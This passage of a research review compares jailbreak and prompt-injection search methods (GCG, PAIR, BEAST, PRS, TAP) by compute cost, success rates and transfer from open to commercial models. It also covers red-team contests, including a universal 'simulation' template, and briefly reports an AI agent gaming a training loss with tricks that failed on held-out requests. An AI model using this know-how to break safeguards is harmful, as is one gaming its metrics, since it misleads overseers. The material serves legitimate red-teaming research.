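This ordering is the opposite of the one in AgentDojo, but the results don't conflict, because TAP's lead in AgentDojo came from direct attacks. The rates are also low enough for baseline compliance to matter. GPT-4 complied with 8% of Zou and colleagues' requests without any suffix, so a TAP score of 9.5% could reflect almost no transfer. GCG scored only 9% on Llama 2 in the same study. Suffixes that do better on a new model than on Llama 2 may do so more because the new model is weak than because the suffixes transfer well.

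Transfer between two models from the same company can be almost complete or fail entirely, depending on the software around them. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, including prompts optimised on GPT-5 mini and applied unchanged to the larger GPT-5. With a memory that retrieves relevant passages, the success rate fell only from 80% to 70%. With Mem0, another memory system, it fell from 85% to zero. The paper attributes this failure to Mem0's need for more precisely formatted injections, which the search would have to adapt to each model.

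### Attacks from red-teaming competitions

The broadest evidence on recent commercial models comes from public competitions in which people wrote attacks by hand. In the spring 2025 contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), volunteers attacked agents built on 22 models, using both direct requests and hidden instructions. Claude models resisted best. A later contest, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, included a systematic test of transfer. The paper reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final reply.

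The organisers then took 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them on all 13 models and two others.

| Target | Share of the attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

These rates include attacks tried again on the model they were written for, which is not transfer. This makes a considerable difference for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 2.5% rate is about 67 successes. The collection contains 44 attacks that originally succeeded against Opus, and at least half of them worked again, so at least 22 of the 67 successes were repeats. Attacks from other models therefore succeeded at most 1.7% of the time.

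Transfer was strongly asymmetric when attacks were grouped by the model they first beat. The 44 attacks that first beat Opus worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that first beat Qwen3 VL had success rates of 0% on Opus, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on the weaker models. Attacks that first beat GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 fell in between, with success rates over 10% on every target except Opus.

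Dziemian and colleagues suggest that beating a robust model requires exploiting a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, which many models share. A simpler explanation, that attacks differ in strength and models in resistance, would produce much the same pattern. Suppose 100 attacks have strengths from 1 to 100, a weak model fails against any attack above 20, and a strong model fails only against those above 95. Eighty attacks beat the weak model, and five of them (6%) also beat the strong one. All five that beat the strong model also beat the weak one. This asymmetry comes entirely from selecting the attacks that beat the first model, since no attack in the example exploits a special kind of weakness.

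The real figures of 44% to 81% are below the 100% in the example. Some of the gap is noise, because the organisers ran each attack only once per model and even repeats on the original model often failed. The rest is presumably because models have different weaknesses. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks seem to transfer unaided more often than they did.

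A few attacks transferred widely. One participant produced 63 successful attacks from a single template, with only small differences in wording. The template, which a person wrote in readable prose, told the agent that it was inside a simulation. It worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, and was the closest thing in the contest to a universal suffix.

The contest's conditions favoured attackers. They could see the whole conversation before writing the injection, most models ran without extended reasoning, and the organisers asked companies to switch off additional filters. Attacks would probably succeed less often against the products people use. The 16% on Gemini 3 Pro is well below the 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better defences are probably part of the reason, but participants could not attack the newer model, so none of the attacks had been selected for beating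 it.

The asymmetry puts automated searches at a disadvantage when they run on small open models. GCG and BEAST usually search on models like Vicuna or Qwen3-4B, which are far easier to break than commercial models. A search that stops at its first success on such a model tends to return an attack just strong enough to beat it. People wrote the attacks in the contest and GCG generated them in the AgentDojo study, but in both, attacks that had beaten a Qwen model worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a robust closed model, less than 2% of the time.

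## Comparisons at equal computing cost

When Hofer and colleagues timed GCG and TAP on agents, they didn't count GPT-5's processing on OpenAI's servers, so the hours per run don't show which attack used less computation. This matters because more computation tends to help any attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* finds that success at attacking text classifiers rises smoothly as the attacker uses more computation. If one attack uses a hundred times as much computation as another, its higher score may reflect only that difference.

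### Counting the computation

Most studies count 2 FLOPs per parameter per token for a forward pass. A target with 7 billion parameters therefore uses 1.4 TFLOPs (trillion FLOPs) to score a candidate of 100 tokens, including the request and target phrase, and 4.2 to compute a gradient. A standard GCG step scores 512 candidates and computes one gradient:

$$512 \times 1.4 + 4.2 \approx 721 \text{ TFLOPs}$$

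The gradient accounts for less than 1% of this. GCG is expensive because it scores so many candidates.

PAIR uses several models. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, add up the cost of running each one:

$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = 2N_A L_A + 2N_T L_T + 2N_J L_J$$

$N$ is a model's number of parameters and $L$ is the number of tokens it processes, for the attacker ($A$), target ($T$) and judge ($J$). If all three have 7 billion parameters and process 1,500, 400 and 600 tokens respectively, one query requires 21 + 5.6 + 8.4 = 35 TFLOPs. The table uses these invented but plausible lengths to calculate the compute for full runs.

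| Search | One step | Full run | GCG total ÷ this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps | 721 TFLOPs | 360,000 TFLOPs | 1 |
| BEAST, width 15 | 336 TFLOPs | 13,000 TFLOPs | 27 |
| PAIR, 90 queries | 35 TFLOPs | 3,150 TFLOPs | 114 |

GCG uses about 2,800 times as many queries as PAIR, but only 114 times as many FLOPs. The FLOP comparison also depends heavily on PAIR's helper models, the attacker and the judge. If each had 70 billion parameters, a full PAIR run would take about 27,000 TFLOPs, twice as many as BEAST.

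*Claudini* (2026) also counts FLOPs, to set a fixed budget for attack algorithms found by AI agents. But outsiders cannot count FLOPs for a closed model whose size is secret. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) add in *Fair ASR* that two attacks with equal FLOPs may send very different numbers of prompts to the target, and each prompt risks detection. They compare black-box attacks by the number of calls to the target instead.

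Their results show that the choice of budget can reverse a ranking. Within five calls, Best-of-N, an attack that repeatedly tries random changes to a request, broke Llama-3.1-8B on 43.5% of requests, compared with 60.5% for TAP. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. On GPT-4o, however, TAP still led after 100 calls, 85.0% to 54.5%. The study covers only direct attacks, which are tested on the model they query, so it does not measure transfer to other models.

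Counting steps is less informative, because what counts as a step varies widely between attacks. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reduces an attack's score according to the effort each success took. This lowers GCG's scores by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points across three model families, and PAIR's by more. The paper suggests that PAIR loses more because its iterations take more computation than GCG's, which is the opposite of the FLOPs estimate above.

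### Five attacks under one limit on unnatural text

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks (GCG, BEAST, PAIR, AutoDAN and PRS) on ten open models, with 300 requests from the HarmBench collection. AutoDAN, which is a different method from AutoDAN-2, is a genetic algorithm in which a language model rewrites the most promising prompts. PRS puts the request inside a handwritten template, adds a suffix and changes the suffix's tokens at random. It keeps a change if it makes a compliant opening more likely.

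Every prompt had to pass the same filter for unnatural text. The filter uses an N-gram language model, which estimates how likely a token is from the few tokens before it, simply by counting how often they occur together. Boreiko and colleagues used pairs of tokens and counted them in a trillion tokens of books, code, web pages and other text. The filter computes the perplexity of every run of eight tokens:

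$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

where $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ is the share of occurrences of the first token that the second one follows. The team set the limit at 38,276, which 99.9% of ordinary text passes. Suppose a normal pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a bizarre one 1 in a billion. A run with one bizarre pair scores about 7,200 and passes, but a run with two scores about 52,000 and fails.

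Without changes, GCG and PRS mostly fail this test. GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B dropped from 36% to zero, and PRS's dropped to zero on all ten models. The team therefore adapted all five attacks to propose only text that passes it. The table shows success rates for the adapted versions, with each model instructed to be safe.

| Target | PRS | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
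| Llama-2-7B | 63% | 24% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 8% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 7% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 30% | 50% | 27% | 10% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95% | 60% | 55% | 17% | 32% |
| Average of all ten | 82% | 24% | 19% | 13% | 10% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that discrete optimisation, which searches directly over tokens, significantly outperforms attacks written by language models. PRS accounts for nearly all of that difference. The other two token searches, GCG and BEAST, average 17%, while AutoDAN and PAIR, which rely on the language model Mixtral, average 16%.

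FLOP counts also understate the work behind PRS because it starts from a ready-made prompt template, as Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge. That template may account for much of its success. In tests by He and colleagues, eight fixed templates that disguise a request as a coding task broke Llama-3.1-8B on 95.5% of requests without any search, and a single template broke it on 62%. The judge and prompts were different, but these results make it less clear that random search explains PRS's 96% on the same model.

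In Boreiko and colleagues' direct comparison, the slower GCG beat the faster BEAST on nine of the ten models, even though BEAST had no time limit. BEAST's success rate on Vicuna-13B was 32%, far below the 93% that Sadasivan and colleagues reported for two-minute runs. Sadasivan and colleagues allowed five replies and looked for refusal phrases, whereas Boreiko and colleagues used a trained judge that agreed with human labels on 92% of 2,000 replies.

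However, the attacks did not use equal compute to reach these final scores. Each had its own stopping rule, and a full GCG run uses roughly 27 times as many FLOPs as BEAST. PAIR was limited to 60 queries, with Mixtral as attacker and judge. With the token counts assumed earlier, that would take as much compute as about 17 of GCG's 500 steps if one counts all of Mixtral's 47 billion parameters, or about 5 if one counts only the roughly 13 billion it uses for each token. The team also plotted success against FLOPs, and PRS does best on both in that comparison.

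The amount of compute PRS needs varies enormously. Without the N-gram filter, one successful suffix for Llama-2-7B took about $10^{14}$ FLOPs, while the median over the first 50 requests was $3.4\times10^{16}$. The filter raised the median to $5.2\times10^{16}$. Replacing the N-gram model with Llama 2's own perplexity made the median 4.5 times as high, at $2.3\times10^{17}$, because every proposed suffix had to go through Llama 2 for a naturalness check. PRS succeeded on 62% of requests with either filter.

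Boreiko and colleagues measured transfer only for GCG and PRS. They took prompts made on Llama-2-7B for 50 requests and tried them on three GPT models and three large open models. As they tightened the filter, success on Llama 2 fell sharply, but transfer to most targets stayed high. At a limit that 95% of ordinary text passes, it was difficult to exceed 25% success on Llama 2 with PRS. Success on the source model is evidently a poor guide to transfer here, perhaps because every PRS suffix is used with the same template. Without transfer results for BEAST and PAIR, the comparison can't show whether faster attacks transfer less.

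### A scaling law that favours prompting

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared four families of attack: optimisation, prompts that a model refines itself, selection from many samples, and genetic algorithms. For each, they fitted a saturating exponential to success as FLOPs increased. In its simplest form, this curve is

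$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-C/C_0}\right)$$

where $C$ is the computation used, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that success approaches, and $C_0$ sets how quickly it gets there. At $C = C_0$, an attack has reached 63% of its ceiling.

Wang and colleagues found that prompting attacks tend to be the most compute-efficient. To find out why, they started prompting and optimisation attacks from the same state and compared the next update. Prompt rewriting made better progress. Prompting attacks also combined high success with natural-looking text, and requests for misinformation were usually easier than other requests. These findings cover only success on the model under attack, so they do not show whether the prompts transfer to other models.

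Both studies could be right if they measure different parts of the curve. For example, a prompting attack might have a ceiling of 60% and a $C_0$ of 100 TFLOPs, while a token search might have a ceiling of 90% and a $C_0$ of 10,000 TFLOPs.

| Budget | Prompting attack | Token search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 TFLOPs | 60% | 9% |
| 20,000 TFLOPs | 60% | 78% |

The prompting attack is more efficient, but the token search eventually succeeds more often. GCG's lead over PAIR in the N-gram comparison could easily come from its far larger budget. PRS doesn't fit this explanation, because it also did best for the compute it used, but its handwritten template makes it partly a prompting attack.

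The filter for unnatural text doesn't explain the disagreement, since it should hurt token searches most and PAIR's average was about 13% with or without it. The choice of models probably matters more. PAIR broke Starling-7B on 51% of requests but both Llama 2 models on only 2%, so a study with fewer models like Llama 2 would make prompting look much better. Wang and colleagues found misinformation much easier to elicit, so the choice of requests matters too. The result for optimisation also depends on which method represents it, because PRS and GCG differ by an average of 58 points in the same test.

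### Spending the budget on more replies

An attacker can also use computation to draw more replies from the target instead of improving the prompt. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), using four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They saved the prompt from every step of each attack and drew many replies to each prompt. They could then calculate what any split of the computing budget between improving the prompt and drawing replies would have achieved.

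One GCG step takes as much computation as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens, one BEAST step as much as 45, and one PAIR step as much as 35. Moving computation from search steps to replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points at equal FLOPs, and matched the standard attack's success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation. Published attacks usually generate a single reply at the end, but Beyer and colleagues found that 100 to 200 would be the most efficient number for matching those attacks' results.

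To separate the effect of better prompts from that of extra tries, the team also scored the prompt from each step on its own. Only GCG's prompts, and to a lesser extent PAIR's, improved consistently during the search. BEAST's did not, which suggests that much of its success with repeated tries comes from the number of tries rather than from better prompts.

GCG's improvement was slow to start. On Llama-3.1-8B, sampling 50 replies per request produced a jailbreak for 46% of requests after 5 steps and 79% after 250. Sampling 50 replies without a suffix also succeeded for 46% of requests, so the first 5 steps had apparently achieved nothing. Beyer and colleagues measured success only on the model that the search used. A prompt that works once in 50 tries on that model could transfer quite differently from one that works every time, but they did not test this.

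### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues give more detailed figures for the compute used by prompting and gradient search. They ran GCG, PAIR and a template attack that rewords each request using a random choice from eight fixed templates. For budgets of up to ten steps, they plotted "risk-compute curves", which show the share of requests on which each attack succeeded against the average FLOPs used per request. A search stops as soon as it succeeds, so easy requests add little to the average.

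The main measure is the average computation an attack needs to succeed on half the requests. The table gives it in TFLOPs for six of the models tested, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. "Never" means the attack did not reach a 50% success rate within its budget.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
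| Tülu 3, trained on examples | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tülu 3, final version | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

Templates reached 50% with the least compute on every model, followed by PAIR and then GCG. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, but the budget is very unfavourable to GCG because ten steps of 128 candidates give a total of 1,280, or 0.5% of a standard run. GCG's first five steps achieved little in Beyer and colleagues' experiments, so the result shows that GCG is a poor choice for a very small budget but reveals little about longer searches.

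The judge also favours PAIR. It is given the attacker's prompt but not the original request, so an attack can succeed by changing the subject. In the paper's own example of a PAIR success, the original request was for help downloading from a piracy site without getting caught. By the tenth rewrite, the attacker was asking how to share open-source software, which is legal, and the judge still counted the answer as a jailbreak. Boreiko and colleagues gave their judge the original request, which is probably one reason PAIR never exceeded 51% in their tests.

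Ehghaghi and colleagues also find that larger models resist GCG better, since reaching 50% success on Qwen2.5-7B took 20 times as much computation as on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Much of that increase arises because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so scoring each candidate takes about 15 times as much computation. The drop in success from 99% to 73% is better evidence of real resistance.

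For templates, compute rose only 2.8 times, but most of it goes to the judge, which has 8 billion parameters regardless of the target model. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, generating a reply takes at most about 0.3 TFLOPs, so the judge accounts for over 90% of the 8 TFLOPs total. The judge's published input length of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens would imply 29 to 35 TFLOPs per step, which is more than the reported total for the whole attack. Those lengths may be in characters instead, since 2,000 characters are roughly 500 tokens and would take about 8 TFLOPs.

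Surprisingly, GCG succeeded more often on Tülu 3, an open model, after later stages of training. The developers released a copy after each stage, and GCG succeeded on 31% of requests after training on example conversations, 52% after preference tuning, and 54% after a last stage of reinforcement learning. Meade and colleagues found that preference-tuned models resisted GCG better, but they compared different model families, while the Tülu copies share a base model. Extra safety training also made Qwen3-4B easier for GCG to break, though harder for PAIR. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks written in ordinary language, which would not prepare the model for GCG's odd strings.

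Unlike most of the studies that count FLOPs, this one includes a transfer test, though only for GCG. Suffixes made on Qwen2.5-0.5B broke the larger and newer Qwen3-8B on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. (The paper's description of its methods lists a Tülu model as the source, but its results all list Qwen2.5-0.5B.) Transfer is attractive because searching on such a small model takes very little compute. The paper gives no success rate for Qwen3-8B without a suffix, so some of the 15% may be requests it would have answered anyway.

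Transfer rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. Ehghaghi and colleagues infer that the quality of the suffix and the resistance of the target limit transfer, and that more computation would not help. Ten steps are too few to establish that. If each search ended at its first success on the source model, as in the paper's general procedure, most suffixes stopped changing early because the source was easy to break. The curve would then have levelled off even if a longer search could have improved transfer.

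## Experiments on early stopping and overfitting

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for only ten of the usual 500 steps, so the levelling off they saw does not show how the remaining 490 steps affect transfer. A direct test would stop the same search at several points and try each suffix on requests or models that the search did not use. If later suffixes transfer worse, the search has overfitted. If they transfer about equally well, an attacker can stop early and save most of the computation.

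### GCG's transfer curve over 500 steps

In 2023, Zou and colleagues plotted source loss and transfer over 500 steps of optimising one suffix on four Vicuna and Guanaco models. The source loss fell steeply in the first half of the run and more slowly in the second. Transfer to black-box models rose in the first half and then began to fall. They describe this as a sign of "potential overfitting" and say that fewer steps would have improved their transfer results in some cases.

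The headline transfer rates come from suffixes optimized for the full 500 steps, so they may understate what GCG could have achieved with an earlier stop. But an attacker would have trouble choosing when to stop, because the source loss keeps improving and doesn't show when transfer starts to decline, and testing each version on the closed model would reveal the attempts. Stopping when the loss flattens would have worked fairly well in this run, but one run can't show that transfer usually peaks at that point.

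Comparing the midpoint and final suffixes also can't show that the decline was more than luck. The 250 steps between them change each of the 20 positions about 12 times on average, so the two suffixes may have little in common. Comparing them could be much like comparing suffixes from two separate runs, which varied with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points in Meade and colleagues' tests.

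Transfer could also have risen in the first half because of the extra requests by themselves. GCG's universal search adds requests gradually, so a suffix from step 50 was probably optimised on fewer of them than one from step 250. The extra requests are less likely to explain the later fall, since searching on more requests should help a suffix generalise.

### Ten steps against 500 on Mistral

In an appendix to *AnchorRep*, a paper about a defence, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the number of steps more directly. They ran GCG on Mistral-7B for ten source requests, stopped it at six different step counts, and tried the suffixes on eight other requests to the same model.

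| GCG steps | Average loss | Transfer to new requests | Successes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 | 30.0% | 24 |
| 25 | 2.40 | 31.2% | 25 |
| 50 | 1.88 | 32.5% | 26 |
| 100 | 1.55 | 35.0% | 28 |
| 200 | 1.38 | 33.8% | 27 |
| 500 | 1.06 | 36.2% | 29 |

The last column is a calculation, assuming one suffix per source request and one reply per pair. All six percentages fit it.

The extra 490 steps cut the loss from 2.94 to 1.06, which raises the corresponding probability from about 5% to 35% (for the whole target phrase, or for a typical token if the team averaged the loss over tokens). Yet they produced only five more successes. With GCG's standard 512 candidates per step, a ten-step search scores 5,120 candidates, fewer than the 8,775 in a full BEAST run at width 15. On these figures, GCG can use about as little compute as a fast search and keep most of its cross-prompt transfer.

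Five successes out of 80 is well within chance. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between 500 steps and ten is

$$0.3625 - 0.300 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3625 \times 0.6375}{80} + \frac{0.300 \times 0.700}{80}}$$

or about 6 ± 15 percentage points. The extra steps could have reduced transfer by 8 points or increased it by 21. This is only a rough guide, because the 80 pairs share ten suffixes and eight requests and so aren't independent.

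The steadiness of the rise, with only one neighbouring pair of rows out of order, may be more convincing than its size if the six results are independent. In that case, an ordering at least this regular would appear less than 1% of the time if steps made no difference. But if the rows are snapshots of the same ten searches, each result carries over much of the one before, and simple random drift would produce such an ordering about 9% of the time.

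Judge errors could also hide part of a real gain. The team's judge combines text rules with the safety classifier WildGuard. On a benchmark of 500 responses, it flagged 72% of the harmful ones and about 9% of the others. At those rates, a true gain of 10 points would show up as about 6.

### The missing control

A bigger problem is that Wertheizer and colleagues don't describe a control that omits the suffix or replaces it with random tokens. Such a control matters more for Mistral than for most models, because Mistral answered 43% of requests without an attack in Sadasivan and colleagues' tests.

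If Mistral would have answered two of the eight test requests without an attack, those two would account for 20 successes in every row. Ten steps of search would then have added four successes and 500 steps nine, so ten steps would have kept less than half of the real transfer, not five-sixths of it. The five-sixths figure holds if Mistral would have answered none of the eight, and without the control, either case is possible.

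Other results in the paper suggest that the baseline was not zero. The team also tried suffixes that GCG had optimised on 17 other models against Mistral. Success ranged from 19% to 38% depending on the source model, with an average of 29%, almost the same as the 30% after ten steps. Suffixes made on Llama-3-8B worked on about 1% of requests to Llama 3 itself but 27% of those to Mistral. A few failed suffixes may transfer, but more likely Mistral would have answered many of these requests with almost any string attached.

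The success rate also depends heavily on which requests are tested. In a larger cross-prompt test on Mistral, described below, suffixes from four of the five harm categories worked on misinformation requests 100% of the time, but no category's suffixes worked more than 48% of the time on chemical and biological requests. Including more misinformation requests in a small test set could easily shift the overall rate by more than the six-point difference between ten steps and 500.

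On other models, transfer was too low for early stopping to reduce it much. Cross-prompt success was under 1% on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, and 5.3% on Qwen-1.5-14B. Wertheizer and colleagues attribute Mistral's higher rate to weak safety training. That could explain why Mistral's rate was higher than Llama 3's, but not why it was higher than Vicuna's, since Meade and colleagues' universal suffixes worked on an average of 75.8% of new requests on Vicuna.

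The Vicuna searches may have gone badly. In the paper's main collection, suffixes made on Vicuna worked on only 5% or 17% of their own requests (the paper gives both figures). In a separate test with another implementation of GCG, the same team broke undefended Vicuna on 86% of requests. If the cross-prompt test used suffixes from the main collection, most of them had already failed on their own requests. Each suffix was also optimised for one request, while Meade and colleagues used 25 requests.

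### Why high-loss suffixes transferred better

The larger test seems to contradict the step counts. Wertheizer and colleagues took 15 suffixes from five source models, with losses between 0.25 and 2.59, and tested each on Mistral with 29 requests that the suffix wasn't optimised for. Of these attempts, 51.3% succeeded. Suffixes with a loss of at least 1.5 succeeded 71.3% of the time, and the rest 46.3%. They suggest that heavy optimisation fits a suffix too closely to its source request, while lighter optimisation finds a broader weakness.

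The percentages reveal how few suffixes this rests on. They fit only one split of the 15: three high-loss suffixes with 62 successes in 87 attempts, and 12 others with 161 in 348. If all 435 attempts were independent, the 25-point gap would be about 4.5 standard errors, which is overwhelming. But the comparison is really between three suffixes and 12. If suffixes vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in Meade and colleagues' runs, the standard error is

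$$20\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 13 \text{ points}$$

and the gap is only about two standard errors.

A single suffix also accounts for much of the gap. The best one, made for a request about attacking databases, had a loss of 2.04 and worked on 27 of the 29 other requests (93.1%). The other two high-loss suffixes worked in 35 of 58 cases (60%), so excluding the best one shrinks the gap from 25 points to 14.

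Even if the gap is real, a high loss does not mean the search was short. The paper's standard setting for transfer suffixes was 500 steps, and if the searches for these 15 all ran that long, the high losses came from harder requests or better-defended source models. Losses also aren't comparable across different models and target phrases. The invented figures below show how both results can be true.

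| Search | Loss after 10 steps | Transfer after 10 steps | Loss after 500 steps | Transfer after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard request | 3.5 | 60% | 2.0 | 66% |
| Easy request | 2.4 | 30% | 0.4 | 36% |

Each search gains six points of transfer as its loss falls. However, the finished suffix with the higher loss transfers far better than the other, because its search was ahead on transfer from the start. Stopping the easy search at a loss of 2.0 would give up some of its six-point gain without making its suffix transfer as well as the other one.

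In its appendix, the paper describes the gap as a surprise that needs explaining. But in the main text it says that high-loss and low-loss suffixes transfer at comparable rates, and takes this as evidence that they all exploit a shared weakness. One group has only three suffixes, which is too little data to tell which description is right.

### Training loss and test loss in *Claudini*

*Claudini* (March 2026) reports the loss on a training request separately from the loss on new ones. The target is GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeds if the model labels a harmful request as safe. AI agents developed attack algorithms using one harmful request. The paper then reports results on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, taken from *ClearHarm*, a collection of requests that are useful only for causing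 harm.

| Method | Success on 40 other requests | Test loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 48% | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MAC | 40% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| TAO | 30% | 1.23 | 0.01 |
| Agent-designed, run 1 | 75% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Agent-designed, run 2 | 80% | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The first three methods, all published attacks descended from GCG, had almost no loss on the training request but much more on the others. The agent-designed methods did worse on the training request and far better on the rest. Ranking all five methods by test loss gives their exact order of success, while ranking them by training loss nearly reverses it. Loss therefore seems to be a good guide here as long as it is measured on requests not used for training. It also suits this task unusually well because the target string contains the verdict itself, so the model can't produce the target and then refuse, as Gemma did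 in Boreiko and colleagues' tests.

The 40 results in the table probably come from 40 new searches. The paper describes running each method on held-out targets with a fixed computing budget, and its published examples show a different suffix for each request. If so, the table measures whether an algorithm works on new requests, and it can't show that a suffix with a very low loss on one request fails on others.

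On this reading, it is unclear why the three older methods did better on the training request than on the other 40. Nobody had tuned them on that request, so they had no obvious way to overfit to it. The request may just have been easier for them. The table's caption could also mean that the team reused one suffix on all 40 requests, in which case the gap would be strong evidence of overfitting.

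The success rates for the agent-designed methods are also somewhat inflated. Each agent run produced 100 versions, and the paper reports the one with the highest test success. If all 100 versions had a true success rate of 60% and the results were independent, the best would still score about 80% on 40 requests on average. Versions of one algorithm tested on the same requests are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. I-GCG also benefits from selection, because it is the strongest of 33 existing methods. An earlier abstract for *Claudini* reported much lower rates, up to 40% for the new methods and at most 10% for existing ones, so the absolute rates depend heavily on the version of the experiment.

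Another experiment in *Claudini* shows more clearly the effect of optimising on one model. A standard tuning program adjusted the settings of existing attacks that tried to make Qwen2.5-7B output random tokens. The loss on the tuning targets kept falling while the loss on new targets stalled. The paper also gives losses on new targets for four models not used in the tuning.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (tuned on) | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
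|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, original settings | 4.04 | 3.69 | 4.89 | 2.05 | 2.44 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 |
| ADC, original settings | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 |

Tuning improved I-GCG on all five models, though most on Qwen. The same effort improved ADC, another gradient method, on Qwen but made it worse on every other model. Suffix searches could plausibly also produce both gains that carry over to other models and gains specific to one, but these figures concern an algorithm's settings, and each result still required a new search on the model being tested.

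One agent accidentally came closer to testing the effect of search length. After running out of real improvements, it started each run from the best suffix of the previous one, in effect joining dozens of searches into one long search on the training request. The loss on that request fell from about 1.2 for the agent's best legitimate versions to 0.03. According to the paper, this and the agent's other tricks, such as hunting for lucky random seeds, did not work on held-out requests. That looks like overfitting from too much search on one request, but the agent changed several things at once.

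### Isolating the number of steps

Early stopping seems to do the least harm when suffixes are optimised on one request and reused on other requests to Mistral, though Mistral may have answered many of them anyway. For transfer to closed models, the 2023 curve suggests that stopping around halfway could even help, at least when the search covers several models and requests. Neither experiment varies the number of steps for a search on one small model whose suffixes must then work on a well-defended one, which is the case that matters most to an attacker with little time. The experiments also provide little evidence about BEAST, whose suffix grows by one token per step, so stopping early shortens the suffix as well as the search. Sadasivan and colleagues varied the beam width in their transfer tests, not the stopping point.

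A decisive experiment would save snapshots from each search and keep everything else the same: the source model, the search requests, the suffix length, the candidates per step, the judge and the number of replies. Unlike GCG's usual universal search, it would also have to include all the search requests from the first step. Keeping the source models fixed matters because Zou and colleagues found that transfer also depended on them, and that Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs gave the best average.

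The team would test every snapshot on the same new requests and new models, including snapshots that failed on the source. Dropping the failures would remove more early snapshots than late ones and make short searches look better than they are. The team would also need to test each target on the requests with no suffix, and with random tokens of the same length. If the team wanted to recommend a stopping point, it would have to choose it on one set of targets and test it on another, to avoid the selection effect in *Claudini*.

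The number of independent searches matters more than the number of test requests. To detect a change of $\delta$ points between two snapshots with 80% power, the experiment needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

searches, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between suffixes and $\rho$ is the correlation between an early and a late snapshot of the same search. With $\sigma$ at 20 points and $\delta$ at 6, about the size of the gain on Mistral, this gives 174 searches if the snapshots are unrelated and 35 if their correlation is 0.8. Zhao and colleagues' timings imply about 40 minutes for a full single-request search on Vicuna-7B, so 35 of them would take about a day on one A100, and the shorter searches would cost nothing extra because they are snapshots of the longer ones.

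## Measurements inside the models

Success rates show whether a suffix transfers, but not why. If transferable suffixes all have the same effect inside a model, a fast search should lose little transfer when that effect appears within a few steps, and more when it builds up over hundreds. Researchers can look for such an effect in open models by recording activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. An activation pattern that accompanies transfer may not cause it, so the more informative experiments also change the pattern and check whether transfer changes.

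### Refusal direction, suffix push and orthogonal shift

Ball and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using 100 random seeds for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. This produced 10,000 suffixes per model. They analysed each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. A human checker agreed with their automatic judge on 98.65% of 2,000 replies.

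Their measurements use the refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}^{\text{harm}}_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{a}^{\text{harmless}}_j$$

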